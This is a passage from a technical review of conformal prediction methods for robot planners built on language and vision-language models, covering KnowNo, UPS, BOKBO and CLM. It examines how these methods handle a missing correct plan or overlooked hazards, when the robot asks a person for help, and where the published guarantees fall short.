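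However, letter probabilities are not always available. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding*, point out that methods of this kind need access to a model's internals, which state-of-the-art VLMs do not provide. Their system, which finds the object a user describes, works without this access. It estimates confidence for each image region from how often the VLM was right about similar labelled cases. A conformal threshold on these estimates then selects the regions the robot should ask about.

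On one standard test set, the outside estimates raised the VLM Molmo's share of correct first choices only from 78.3% to 79.6%. A measure of how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones rose much more, from 69.5 to 80.9, and a conformal threshold depends on that ranking. A constraint generator built on a closed VLM would need a similar substitute, with a threshold recalibrated for the new score.

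### A guarantee for one calibration set

KnowNo replaces the usual average guarantee with a stronger one that holds with high probability for one fixed calibration set, to protect against an unlucky batch of calibration scenes. This guarantee requires scenes drawn independently from the same source, a slightly stronger condition than exchangeability.

Let ε̂ be the error rate used to compute the threshold from N calibration scenes, and let v be (N + 1)ε̂ rounded down. If no two scores are equal, the threshold's coverage varies between calibration sets according to a beta distribution with parameters N + 1 − v and v. Ren and colleagues use N = 400 and choose ε̂ so that only 1% of this distribution lies below the target coverage, 1 − ε. With probability 1 − δ = 99%, the calibration set therefore gives a threshold that reaches the target on new scenes.

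For a target of 85%, this means setting ε̂ to about 0.11 instead of 0.15. The threshold moves from the 341st to the 357th smallest of the 400 scores, and average coverage rises to about 89%. Accepting four extra percentage points of coverage seems reasonable, since it avoids recalibrating before every new scene.

In a plan with several steps, each action alters what the robot sees next, so the steps are not independent. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole sequences and scores each by its worst step, as Wang and colleagues later did with missions. If the correct options in three steps score 0.70, 0.85 and 0.30, the sequence scores 0.30. *CoFineLLM* (2025), which fine-tunes a language model for conformal planning, still uses this score.

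The robot can apply this threshold at each step without knowing the later ones, because the lowest confidence in a sequence meets the threshold exactly when the confidence at every step does. The calibration sequences assume that all earlier actions were correct. This assumption doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the robot stays on the correct path, with help if necessary, as long as every set contains the correct option, and the first set without it counts as a failure of the whole plan.

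Omissions do more harm in multi-step plans. If the correct step is missing from the generated options once in a long plan, and the model gives "an option not listed here" a probability of 0.04 at that point, the whole plan scores 0.04. Enough such plans in the calibration set lower the minimum confidence for every step, including the easy ones, so the robot asks more questions throughout.

### When the correct plan is missing

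If none of the four generated plans is right, the outcome depends on which options pass the threshold:

| Options that remain | What follows |
|---|---|
| The residual option and at least one listed plan | The robot asks, and the person supplies the missing plan |
| The residual option alone | Not specified |
| One listed plan | The robot carries out a wrong plan without asking |
| Several listed plans | The robot asks, and the person halts it |
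| None | The robot asks with nothing to offer, and the person halts it |

In the first of these cases, the person names an action that was not on the list, and the robot continues with it, as Ren and colleagues specify in the conference version. The case counts as covered because the set contained the correct label, "an option not listed here". The guarantee over five labels therefore holds no matter how often all four generated plans are wrong.

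The most worrying row is the one with a single listed plan. The guarantee limits the total share of misses, but not how many of them are of this kind. In the earlier example of 1,000 scenes with 80 omissions, coverage would still meet a 90% target exactly if the threshold removed the residual option in all 80 scenes where it was needed and the correct candidate in only 20 of the other 920.

This division of the errors is plausible because a conformal threshold discards the highest nonconformity scores. A model that fails to detect that its list is incomplete gives the residual option little confidence, so those scenes produce some of the highest scores. In the example with the bowls, the residual option received 0.04, far below the required 0.21. If the user had wanted a mug from the cupboard instead, the same probabilities would have led the robot to ask about two wrong bowls.

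One remedy would be to compute a separate threshold for the residual option, using only the calibration scenes with an omission. For 90% coverage in such scenes, a team would need at least nine of them, or about 113 labelled scenes on average if the omission rate is 8%. The robot would also ask more questions, because a more lenient threshold keeps the residual option in many scenes where the list is complete.

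KnowNo's robot is supposed to carry out any single remaining option, but it cannot do so when that option is "an option not listed here", which does not describe an action. Ren and colleagues do not discuss this case, and their proof treats every set containing only the correct label as a success without help. The obvious fix is for the robot to ask a person whenever the set includes "an option not listed here". This restores the guarantee if the person answers correctly.

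The KnowNo paper also does not report how often the residual option was the correct label, so its results do not show how much that option contributed. The tasks suggest that it was rarely correct. The simulated table held only three blocks and three bowls, and the four possible meanings of "next to" (in front, behind, left and right) fit exactly into four generated options. In seven kitchen scenes that the appendix prints with their labels, a listed plan is always correct. But these come from the scenes in which KnowNo had reduced the list to one correct option, so they are a poor guide to the overall rate.

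One prompt in the appendix shows that whether an option counts as omitted can depend on the matching rule. The robot stands at a counter with a top drawer and a middle drawer, and the user wants the Coke "in the drawer". The generated options mention the top drawer and the bottom drawer. Read literally, the list omits the correct plan if the user means the middle drawer. Ren and colleagues also call the lower drawer "bottom" when they describe the possible goals, so whoever labelled the scene probably accepted it as a match. A person reading the option would understand which drawer it means, but a robot at a counter with three drawers might open the wrong one.

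### Experiments on tables and in a kitchen

The simulated tabletop tasks used instructions that were vague about an object ("receptacle" for a bowl), a number or a direction. Ren and colleagues ran 200 trials for each method and each kind of vagueness, with a target of 85%. KnowNo came closest to the target overall. It requested help in 18% of trials with vague objects, 69% with vague directions and 79% with vague numbers. The lower rate for objects makes sense because "receptacle" can only refer to a bowl, while the prompt doesn't indicate which side of the bowl the user prefers.

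Alternatives without a conformal threshold did worse. When the researchers asked the language model which options might be correct, the success rate with vague directions was 35%. Another method asked the model to choose an option under 20 different prompts and used the frequency of each answer as its confidence. In some scenes the model never chose the correct option, so that option had zero confidence, and beyond a certain point more help did not improve the success rate. Leaving the correct option off the list causes a similar ceiling, but here the correct option was on the list.

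Two further experiments used real robots. In the first, an arm sorted three toy foods onto two plates according to a person's tastes, only some of which appeared in the prompt. The target was 75%, with 50 trials for each of the two methods that could ask for help. In the second, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched things, put them away or threw them out, with a target of 85%. (Several plans can be acceptable in both, and KnowNo then aims to keep at least one of them.)

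The comparison method, "cumulative", adds options in order of confidence, highest first, until their combined confidence exceeds a threshold. The team chose the threshold so that the method's success rate would match KnowNo's.

| Task and method | Correct plans | Options per set | Help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 1.72 | 58% of steps |
| Food sorting, cumulative | 76% | 2.04 | 72% of steps |
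| Food sorting, no help | 41% | n/a | none |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 2.22 | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen, cumulative | 87% | 2.38 | 81% of trials |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | n/a | none |
| Kitchen, KnowNo with GPT-3.5 | 87% | 2.50 | 86% of trials |

Conformal prediction reduced the amount of help by 14 percentage points in both settings, but the robots still relied heavily on it. In food sorting, the robot using KnowNo asked at least one question in 92% of trials. In a separate two-armed task where every instruction was ambiguous, the robot asked in 92% of trials and 84% of its plans were correct, just under the 85% target.

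The guarantee covers only the plan, and a correct plan did not always lead to a finished task. In the kitchen, 87% of the robot's plans were correct, but it completed only 76% of its tasks because its movements succeeded about 86% of the time.

In the GPT-3.5 run, which did not involve a physical robot, conformal prediction had a poor score to work with. Success was still above the target, but the share of trials with a question rose from 67% to 86%. GPT-3.5 chose the letters D and E too often, and A and B too seldom. Since the software had shuffled the options, this bias came from positions in the list, not from the meaning of "an option not listed here". In the notes to their code, Ren and colleagues instead describe a bias toward C and D that varies with the context, so adjusting the probabilities of particular letters hardly helps.

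Averages of this kind can hide the failures that matter most for safety. The kitchen tasks came in seven equally likely types, one of which consisted of instructions with an unsafe reading, such as placing "the bowl" on the stove. This type made up about 14% of the tasks, and a target of 85% permits 15% errors, so a robot could have got every task of this type wrong and still met the target. Nothing suggests that this happened, but Ren and colleagues do not break down the results by type. The benchmark for *Introspective Planning* (2024), a later planner that also combines conformal prediction with questions, follows the better practice of adding safety-critical scenes and measuring safety separately.

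One printed example shows a related problem. A user said "Put the soda in the drawer" when the counter held a Sprite and a Coke and there were two drawers to choose from. KnowNo kept only one option, putting the Coke in the top drawer, which happened to be what the user wanted. The researchers attribute this confidence to the language model's bias toward top drawers. If the user had meant the Sprite, the robot would have put away the wrong can without asking.

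### From missing plans to missing hazards

A constraint generator could use KnowNo's method almost unchanged. In the example of the desk with the cup, the VLM would propose its four constraints and the software would add "a constraint not listed here" as a fifth option. The fifth option would be correct because none of the four constraints covers the power strip.

Constraints are easier than plans in one respect, because a safety filter can enforce two remaining constraints at once, though this loses some workspace. A robot can carry out only one next step, so it has to ask for help when two plans remain. With constraints, it needs a person only when the residual option remains. The help rates from the kitchen would therefore probably overstate how often a robot would ask about constraints.

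If the residual option remains, the robot has to stop or ask, because the filter cannot enforce "something else". Asking helps if the person gives the correct answer, which is a much safer assumption for plans than for constraints. The conference version of KnowNo makes this assumption in its algorithm, where help is "always assumed to provide the correct label". This is reasonable when the question is which bowl to use or where to put the Coke, because the correct answer is whatever the user wants, and even a user who has never thought about it can decide on the spot.

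The correct constraint, in contrast, depends on what is on the desk. The person sitting there may have pushed papers over the power strip a month ago and forgotten about it. If the robot asks whether it should avoid anything else, the person could honestly but wrongly answer "no". The robot would then carry the cup over the strip with the person's approval, and the calibration would have recorded the scene as covered.

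Suppose that the correct constraint is missing from the list in 80 of 1,000 scenes. If the prediction set contains the correct listed constraint in 840 scenes, and the residual option in 60 of the 80 scenes where the correct constraint is missing, coverage over all labels is 90%. If the person who answers identifies the missing hazard with probability q, the filter receives a correct constraint in 84% + 6% × q of all scenes. This is 87% if q is one half, and 90% only if the person always identifies the hazard. A team could include human error in its calibration by having ordinary users answer the questions and counting a scene as a miss whenever the user fails to name the hazard that an expert later finds. Ren and colleagues mention modelling human error as future work.

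Labelling hazards would also take more effort. Labelling 400 examples took the KnowNo team about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step ones. The experimenters had generated the scenes from templates and knew the user's goal in each. To label hazards correctly, somebody would have to inspect every desk, including under the papers.

A more basic limit is that the residual option cannot distinguish scenes that look identical to the camera. Two desks might look the same even though one has a power strip hidden under its papers. Apart from random variation, the VLM writes the same list for both desks and gives the residual option the same confidence, so a threshold that keeps the option for one keeps it for the other. The option can help when the image contains some sign of a hazard, such as a cable that disappears under a pile, but without such a sign the robot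 could only ask every time or never.

KnowNo's guarantee excludes this situation by assuming that the text given to the language model describes all relevant objects, an assumption that Ren and colleagues name as their main limitation. In the food-sorting task, the object detector often confused the toy peanut butter with the toy meat patty, so the team avoided placing such items in the same scene. That is a fair way to test a planner on its own, but a constraint generator has to handle the objects that perception gets wrong.

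The estimator by Zhang and colleagues partly addresses this problem. Besides its confidence in each region, it outputs high uncertainty when the calibration set contains few similar cases, and their robot can ask an open question as well as offer choices. A desk unlike any in the calibration set could therefore trigger a question even if the VLM was confident. But the estimates cover only regions the system has already found in the image, so a strip under the papers on an ordinary-looking desk would not raise the uncertainty.

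Even when a person names the power strip, the software has to turn the answer into a constraint that the filter accepts. If it cannot, or if nobody is there to answer, the residual option remains and the filter needs a default. The simplest default is to stop. A less drastic one would follow CORE and let the cup move only over surfaces that the VLM has labeled safe.

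## Policy steering with "none of the above": when every candidate is wrong

KnowNo's guarantee covers only the choice of a plan, so a robot can choose the right plan and still drop the cup while carrying it out. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) presents uncertainty-aware policy steering (UPS), which chooses among movements proposed by the robot's own controller rather than among plans. "None of the above" is the correct answer when every proposed movement would fail at the task, so in UPS this option signals that the controller has failed to generate a workable movement.

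The controller is a diffusion policy, a neural network that imitates human demonstrations and can produce a different movement each time it runs. At each decision point it samples K = 10 movements, and a second network, called a world model, predicts the future camera images that would result from each one. The policy plans only a short stretch at a time, so it generates one stretch, the world model predicts the resulting images, and the policy uses those images to plan the next stretch.

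A VLM describes the predicted outcome of each movement in a sentence, such as "The robot inserts the block into the back right hole." The software merges movements with the same description into one option and adds "none of the above". A VLM verifier then compares the options with the user's instruction and gives each a probability.

In one illustration, the sampled movements have three different outcomes, and the right response depends on what the user asked for:

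| Option | "Back left corner" | "My dominant-hand side" | "Front left hole" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot fails to insert the block | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Block in the back left hole | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Block in the back right hole | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| None of the above | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.87 |
| Response | act | ask | request intervention |

Any minimum confidence above 0.15 and up to 0.39 produces the responses in the last row.

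### The score and its two minima

UPS calibrates on whole tasks, each with two or three decisions (grasping and placing, for example). The nonconformity score of a task is

κ = 1 − min over i of ( min over y in Yᵢ of P(y | xᵢ) ),

where xᵢ is what the verifier reads at decision i, and Yᵢ is the set of options that an annotator marked as correct there. The outer minimum picks the worst decision in the task, as in KnowNo, so that one threshold covers the whole sequence. The inner minimum picks the least probable of the correct options.

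Suppose a user says "put the cup in a bin" and there are two bins. The verifier gives the correct grasp 0.90, the left bin 0.55 and the right bin 0.35. UPS scores the task by its least probable correct option, which gives 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. KnowNo uses the most probable correct option at each step, which would give 1 − 0.55 = 0.45, and it guarantees only that the set contains at least one acceptable option. UPS requires the set to contain all of them (as it would require every constraint in a scene that needs several), so the robot asks which bin the user means instead of guessing. Unfortunately, it also asks users who don't care. One instruction that the team labelled ambiguous was to move the cup "into any bin".

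Yuan and colleagues calibrated on 80 tasks with a target of 85%, which puts the threshold at the 69th smallest score. Half of the tasks had ambiguous instructions, with more than one correct option. Two options cannot both have a probability above 0.5, so these tasks score at least 0.5. Nearly all of them scored between 0.5 and 0.7, and nearly all the other tasks scored below 0.5, so the threshold must lie between 0.5 and 0.7. An option therefore needs a probability of only 0.3 to 0.5 to remain. "None of the above" met this requirement in most of the calibration tasks where it was correct, with a probability above 0.5. With fewer ambiguous instructions in the calibration set, the threshold would be stricter and would probably remove that option more often.

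As in KnowNo, the guarantee gives no special protection to "none of the above". In simulation, the policy produced no suitable movement in nine of the 80 calibration tasks. That is 11%, below the permitted 15% error rate, so a verifier could miss every such case and still meet the target.

A separate threshold for these cases would help here too. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) describes one for a system that steers a robot policy through language. The threshold is calibrated only on cases where steering made the result worse, and in such cases the probability of wrongly permitting steering is at most α. With UPS's nine tasks, a threshold for 85% coverage would have to be the highest of the nine scores.

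It is also somewhat unclear which guarantee UPS has. Yuan and colleagues write that they follow KnowNo in using the guarantee for one fixed calibration set, but their threshold formula lacks the correction that this guarantee needs. Without the correction, coverage varies around 85% from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points.

### Act, ask or request intervention

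If a single movement remains, the robot carries it out and then makes its next decision. If several options remain, a VLM writes a question for the user and works the answer into the instruction. The verifier then scores the options again, and this repeats until only one is left. If the remaining option is "none of the above", the robot starts one of the sampled movements at random and a person corrects it by remote control. This improves on KnowNo, which does not specify what to do when only its residual option remains.

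The corrections also train a small second network to learn the difference between what the person did and what the policy would have done. UPS later applies that network's corrections to half of the samples. Because this changes the generator, the team recalibrates the verifier.

If a set contains both "none of the above" and a movement, the robot asks a question, as it does for any set with more than one entry. Whether asking helps depends on what the verifier is unsure about.

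Take the instruction "my dominant-hand side hole" and suppose that all ten movements end in the right hole. A VLM that scores the options directly strongly favours the right hole, since no other success is on offer. UPS counters this by having the VLM first list the intents θ that the user might have, and then score the options under each:

P(y | options, instruction) = Σ P(y | options, θ) × P(θ | instruction),

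where the sum runs over the intents. If the user is equally likely to mean left or right, and "none of the above" gets 0.95 under "left" and 0.05 under "right", its total is 0.5. Both the right hole and "none of the above" then remain, and the robot asks. If the user answers "left", none of the samples fits the new instruction, and the next round should leave only "none of the above".

The question is useless if the user has already said "the right hole" and the verifier assigns low confidence to the movement getting the block in. The answer adds nothing to the instruction, so the next round will probably produce the same set, and the loop has no other way to end. An easy fix would be to request intervention after one question fails to help. UPS also has no rule for an empty set, which can occur when no option reaches the minimum confidence.

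The guarantee also applies only to the user's original instruction, because the calibration tasks contain no rewritten ones. Rewritten instructions are usually clearer, so this probably does little harm.

### Experiments with a nut, a cup and a block

Yuan and colleagues tested UPS on three tasks. In one, a simulated arm placed a square nut on a peg with the nut's handle facing left or right. In the other two, a real arm put a cup into one of two bins, marked "clean" and "dirty", and inserted a table leg into one of two holes. The policies had learned from 100 to 120 demonstrations per task. Each test used 20 clear instructions and 20 ambiguous ones.

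The first experiment tested only the prediction sets, combining three ways of obtaining probabilities (asking the VLM directly, asking it to reason step by step first, and listing intents) with three ways of building a set. Listing intents with a conformal threshold reached the 85% target and best balanced coverage against how often the robot asked questions. Step-by-step reasoning often led the VLM to treat even clear instructions as ambiguous, so the robot asked nearly every time. The ideal set has two options for an ambiguous instruction and one otherwise. The team charted set sizes and coverage for each kind of case but did not print the values, so a precise comparison is difficult.

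The VLM output its probabilities as numbers in its answer. This worked better than using KnowNo's letter probabilities, which were biased toward certain options regardless of the instruction. The method also requires no access to the model's internals, so a constraint generator built on a closed VLM could use it.

The second experiment measured how often the robot completed the task. Forewarn is an earlier version of the pipeline without calibration or questions. HG-DAgger and EnsembleDAgger are methods for collecting human corrections: in HG-DAgger a person watches and takes over at will, while in EnsembleDAgger the robot requests help when several copies of the policy disagree. The success rates that Yuan and colleagues report are, for clear and ambiguous instructions:

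| Method | Nut (simulated) | Cup | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 45% / 25% | 35% / 35% | 30% / 30% |
| EnsembleDAgger, after retraining | 45% / 30% | 40% / 50% | 30% / 35% |
| HG-DAgger, after retraining | 60% / 45% | 50% / 55% | 30% / 40% |
| Forewarn | 65% / 25% | 80% / 50% | 65% / 40% |
| UPS | 60% / 55% | 85% / 65% | 70% / 55% |
| UPS, after retraining | 70% / 65% | 90% / 80% | 75% / 70% |

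(For Forewarn with the nut and ambiguous instructions, the appendix gives 0% instead of 25%.)

Before retraining, UPS outperformed Forewarn by 15 to 30 percentage points with ambiguous instructions, but by almost nothing with clear ones. The second result bears on omissions because, with a clear instruction, the robot needs help mainly when all ten movements are wrong. A verifier that had become much better at recognising such cases should have produced a larger gain there.

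The appendix reports results for 20 simulated tasks with clear instructions. UPS completed 12, requested help correctly in four, requested it needlessly in two, and carried out a failing movement in two. Forewarn completed 13, requested help correctly in four, and carried out a failing movement in three. The simulated test set contained five clear instructions for which no sample was suitable. If the 20 tasks included these five, both systems correctly requested help in four of them. Forewarn could do so because its prompt also offers "an option not listed here".

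Four out of five is decent, but it is compatible with a true rate between 28% and 99%. In the cup task, UPS requested help correctly in one of the 20 clear trials and carried out a failing movement in one. The breakdown does not show whether the verifier approved a visibly bad outcome or the world model predicted the wrong outcome, so it gives only a rough idea of the verifier's skill.

After retraining, the robot completed 34 of 40 cup tasks. In the other six, it carried out a movement that the verifier had approved, and the movement failed. It never asked for help. Yuan and colleagues take the 85% success rate as support for their theorem. However, the theorem assumes that the predicted outcomes and their descriptions are correct, and one would not want a safety mechanism to let every remaining failure happen without a request for help.

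UPS did reduce human work. With UPS, people intervened in 6% of time steps for the cup, compared with 10% for HG-DAgger and 16% for EnsembleDAgger. For the block it was 5%, compared with 6% and 26%, and for the nut about 6%, compared with 20% and 27%. The measure counts a question as a single time step, which favours UPS, but it leaves out the effort of watching the robot in HG-DAgger.

### BOKBO: abstaining from the best of several bad movements

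*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026), a preprint whose title stands for "best of K bad options", studies robots that sample K movements and carry out the one with the highest score. That movement may still be unsafe, so BOKBO lets the robot abstain. A small network uses camera images, the task and the movement to predict the risk that the robot would violate a safety limit, and the robot abstains if that risk is above a conformal threshold.

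BOKBO has no "none of the above" entry and applies the threshold only to the winning movement. When it abstains, another of the K movements may have been safe.

The threshold τ is supposed to be the highest value for which the n calibration decisions satisfy

(1/n) × (number of decisions with sᵢ ≤ τ and an unsafe result) ≤ ε − 1/(n + 1),

where sᵢ is the predicted risk. (The printed formula asks for the lowest such value, with which the robot would never move.) This limits how often the robot both acts and causes a violation. The preprint's theorem makes a stronger claim, that among the movements the robot carries out, at most a share ε is unsafe. That does not follow. If the robot acts in 78% of cases and 5% of all cases are unsafe executions, the share among its actions is 0.05/0.78, or about 6.4%.

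In simulated pick-and-place tasks with ε = 5%, at most 5% of executed movements were unsafe in 86% of random data splits. The robot acted in 78% of cases. The median unsafe share was 2.7%, compared with 8.6% when the robot never abstained, and task success rose from 68% to 70%. These figures come from 50 test configurations. For 250 configurations, the preprint gives 86% in one table and 94% in another. Even a valid method is expected to exceed 5% in some splits, because the guarantee concerns an average. All experiments were simulated.

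"Unsafe" here almost always meant too much contact force. With a single limit of 50 newtons, 45% of the candidate movements counted as violations, but so did 92% of expert demonstrations with a packet of butter. Singh and colleagues used demonstrations to set a separate limit for each object, which reduced the violation rate to 8.6%. BOKBO thus needs somebody to define the hazard in advance and supply labelled examples of it.

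The most useful result for generated lists is a negative one. It is tempting to use disagreement among the K samples as a free sign of uncertainty. In the main experiments, disagreement had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of random noise in the sampling procedure and about zero with safety violations. The reason is simple. The software produced each candidate by adding noise to one action of the policy, aₖ = a₀ + σξₖ, where ξₖ is random and σ sets the amount of noise. The difference between two candidates is

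aⱼ − aₖ = σ(ξⱼ − ξₖ),

from which the policy's own action a₀ has disappeared. The distance between candidates therefore depends on σ and on chance, but not on the scene.

When the samples came from the policy's own randomness instead, the correlation with the sampling temperature fell to 0.40, and the correlation with violations rose to 0.20 in magnitude. The learned risk predictor reached about 0.4 under both procedures. Sampling a VLM several times resembles this second procedure, so disagreement among its constraint lists might carry some information. But if the VLM overlooks the power strip in every sample, its lists won't disagree about it.

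The threshold also depended on the noise level. When Singh and colleagues increased σ from the calibrated maximum of 0.20 to 0.25, the median unsafe share rose to 8.7%, and the 5% limit held in only 34% of splits.

### Rejecting a movement and noticing a hazard

A verifier can reject a list of K movements by checking each one, since "none of the above" is correct exactly when all K fail. For each movement, it compares the predicted outcome with the instruction. *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026) supports this approach. Across four simulated tasks, checking the predicted consequences of actions led on average to more successes than V-GPS, which relies on learned estimates of an action's value.

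The same procedure would not reveal the missing constraint in the example of the desk with the cup. A verifier could check "keep clear of the laptop", "keep the cup upright" and the other two entries and find nothing wrong, but none of the four mentions the power strip. To notice the strip, the verifier would have to search the scene for hazards and compare them with the list, which repeats the task the generator just failed.

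Listing intents, as UPS does, would not solve this either. The verifier can infer from the word "left" in an instruction which outcome to look for, even if no sample has it, but "carry the cup across the desk" gives it no reason to look for a power strip.

A VLM could miss the absent constraint even if it inspected the world model's prediction of what happens when the robot obeys only the four listed constraints. The world model could not predict damage to a strip that it does not represent. Constraints also guard against unlikely events. On most trips the cup would cross the papers without spilling, so the predicted outcome would look fine.

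Such an inspection can be narrow. In UPS's cup task, the VLM judges only the final predicted image, and its prompt defines success as a cup standing upright in one of the bins. Several instructions mention water in the cup, but the VLM could give the same description of a movement that spilled half of it on the way as of a careful one.

Neither UPS nor BOKBO compared the two tasks directly, so the size of the difference is unknown. It is probably smaller for hazards in plain view, because a second prompt that checks the objects one at a time can find what the first one missed. The higher recall of Brunke and colleagues' separate prompts suggests this.

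## Drawing more candidates: calibrated stopping rules and the "everything else" label

A VLM's output is partly random, so a hazard that is missing from one answer may appear in the next. The simplest way to lower the omission rate is to ask several times and pool the answers. But every extra answer takes time and usually adds more needless constraints, so somebody has to decide when to stop. Researchers have calibrated stopping rules for language models that write free text, with experiments on trivia, arithmetic, code and X-ray reports, but nobody seems to have tried these methods on robot constraints.

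### A stopping rule with three thresholds

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, calibrated a procedure (CLM for short) that draws answers from a language model one at a time:

1. The model writes a new answer.
2. The software discards the answer if its estimated quality is below a threshold λ₂. Quality here is the probability that the model gave to the text, adjusted for length.
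3. It also discards the answer if its similarity to one already in the set is above λ₁.
4. Otherwise the answer joins the set. If the confidence in the whole set has reached λ₃, sampling stops. If not, the model writes another answer, up to a fixed maximum.

One simple measure of confidence in the set is the number of answers in it. Two better measures are the highest quality among those answers and the sum of their qualities.

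The stopping rule has to draw enough candidates that at least one is likely to be acceptable. Suppose each draw is acceptable with a known probability p, independently of the others. Then k draws all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Keeping this at or below an error rate ε takes at least ln ε / ln(1 − p) draws, so seven are needed when p = 0.3 and ε = 0.1. In practice p is unknown and differs from case to case, so the rule's thresholds have to come from labelled data.

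CLM aims for a set with at least one acceptable answer. *Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission* (Fisch, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) introduced this criterion because datasets often record only one correct answer when several are acceptable. For example, an encyclopedia article on Apollo 11 is as good as one on Michael Collins for checking the claim that Collins took part in the Apollo mission to the moon. Fisch and colleagues therefore scored each calibration case by its best-scoring acceptable answer, and proved that this never makes the sets larger on average.

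Quach and colleagues measured similarity with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. With robot constraints, this measure can give a different hazard a higher similarity score than a paraphrase. In its usual form, the similarity of "keep clear of the laptop" is 0.5 to "avoid the laptop" and 0.73 to "keep clear of the power strip", so a threshold low enough to remove the paraphrase would also remove the new hazard. Calibration would count the loss as a miss, so the guarantee would still hold, but comparing constraints by object and type would make more sense.

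### Testing the settings

With a single threshold, calibration only requires sorting the scores and reading off one of them. Three thresholds have no such order. CLM instead tests many combinations of thresholds, or settings, using a framework called Learn Then Test. For each setting, the null hypothesis is that the true failure rate, the share of cases without an acceptable answer in the set, exceeds ε. If the setting fails on k of n calibration cases, its p-value is

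P(Binomial(n, ε) ≤ k),

the probability of seeing so few failures if the true rate were exactly ε. The setting passes if this is below a chosen δ, such as 5%. With 100 calibration cases and ε = 10%, four failures are few enough (p = 0.024) and five are too many (p = 0.058).

Testing many settings risks approving a bad one by luck. CLM therefore uses part of the calibration data to rank the promising settings, then tests them in that order on the rest and stops at the first failure. This keeps the probability of approving any bad setting below δ. From the approved settings, CLM picks the one that best balances keeping sets small and avoiding draws after an acceptable answer has already appeared. This gives the same kind of guarantee as KnowNo's, for one fixed calibration set.

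Sometimes no setting passes, and CLM returns "null". The team can then give up on the task or use the trivial set that contains every possible answer. Suppose a VLM fails to produce the correct constraint within 20 draws in 8% of scenes. The most lenient setting takes all 20 draws and discards nothing, so it would fail on about 8 of 100 calibration scenes. Its p-value would be 0.32, and CLM would return null for a 90% target. With 1,000 scenes and 80 failures, the p-value would be about 0.02 and the setting would pass, though only a few more failures would be allowed. More calibration data lets a team guarantee coverage closer to the 92% ceiling, but CLM would still return null for a 95% target.

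This is a fairly safe way for a robot to fail, because the team finds out before deploying it. However, CLM either approves a setting for use in all scenes or approves no setting at all, and once a setting is approved, CLM cannot flag a particular scene as too difficult.

### X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia

Quach and colleagues tested CLM on three tasks, with at most 20 draws per case and δ = 5%. A small model wrote reports on chest X-rays, and a report was acceptable if an automatic labeller assigned it the same 14 labels as the radiologist's report. A second model summarised news articles, and a summary was acceptable if it overlapped enough with one written by a person. LLaMA-13B answered trivia questions, and an answer was acceptable if it matched the reference exactly after minor clean-up.

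Over 100 random splits of the data, the average failure rate often matched the permitted rate and never exceeded it. On the trivia questions, averaged over error levels, the better measures of set confidence produced sets less than half as large as those produced by counting the draws. The difference was smaller for long texts.

These results cover only error levels that the models could reach within 20 draws, and those levels can be very high. In the paper's printed X-ray examples, ε was 0.7, so up to 70% of the sets were allowed to contain no acceptable report. Each calibration used about 2,200 to 4,700 labelled cases, while KnowNo used 400.

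One X-ray example shows how much the guarantee depends on the matching rule. Sampling stopped after the third report, which placed scarring in the wrong lung but counted as correct because the 14 labels do not distinguish left from right. A rule that is too strict does less harm. Quach and colleagues prove that if the calibration rule accepts only answers that are truly acceptable, the guarantee also holds for true acceptability. A team labelling constraints should therefore reject doubtful matches, even though this makes the sets larger.

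### Predicting the number of draws

Each individual draw is a separate chance to find the correct answer, so the number of draws until the first acceptable one measures how difficult a case is for the model. Shahrokhi and colleagues, whose minimum achievable error rate came up earlier, predict this number, K, before the model writes anything. If no acceptable answer appears within the budget of M = 25 draws, they set K to 26, which stands for "never found". Every calibration case then has a finite value, and the problem becomes one of conformal regression, in which the prediction is a range of numbers:

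1. A separate predictor, trained on labelled cases, estimates the probability f that a single draw will be acceptable for this input.
2. The formula from the toy case turns f into a first guess, q = ln ε / ln(1 − f), rounded up.
3. On each calibration case, the score is the number of draws by which the guess fell short, max(0, K − q).
4. The conformal threshold on these scores is added to q for each new case. The model draws that many answers, and all the different ones form the prediction set.

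If the total exceeds M, the method abstains on that case. With ε = 0.1 and a conformal threshold of three draws, the VLM would make 7 + 3 = 10 draws on a tidy desk with f = 0.3. On a cluttered desk with f = 0.08, the first guess alone is 28 draws, so the robot would stop or ask a person without generating any constraints.

This ability to abstain on single cases is the main advantage over CLM. The results below are for GPT-4o-mini on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The error levels refer to CLM's guarantee, and Shahrokhi and colleagues tightened their method to match it.

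| Permitted error | CLM abstains | Predicted number of draws: abstains |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 76% |
| 15% | 100% | 43% |
| 20% | 82% to 91% | 4% |
| 25% | 16% to 32% | 0% |

CLM's figures are the share of trials in which no setting passed, given as a range because the team tested four versions. The other column is the share of individual problems that its method refused. CLM also fails at some permitted error rates above the limit set by the model. On competition mathematics, that limit is near 15%, but CLM found no valid setting until the permitted error reached 20%, partly because its filters sometimes discard correct solutions.

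These results depend on a good predictor. The version in the table used the internal activations of a language model that had read the problem. GPT-4o-mini's activations are not public, so the team used those of Phi-2, a much smaller open model, which is encouraging for anyone working with a closed VLM. A simpler version that used only the probability of the problem's text abstained on everything at 10% and 15% error.

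K is useful for robot constraints because it depends on the correct answer. The predictor learns from labelled scenes how often the VLM finds the constraint an expert named. In principle, it could learn that desks with cables and piles of paper are difficult, and make the robot ask there. It would need enough labelled omissions to learn this.

### "Everything else" as a label

In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) ensure that a prediction set is available for every case and every coverage target. Their method, Conformal Prediction with Query Oracle (CPQ), adds an "everything else" label to the answers drawn so far, which stands for any answer not yet drawn.

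In KnowNo, the language model itself rates "an option not listed here". CPQ instead computes the score of "everything else" from how often the drawn answers repeat, so it does not need access to the model's internals or need the model to rate its own list.

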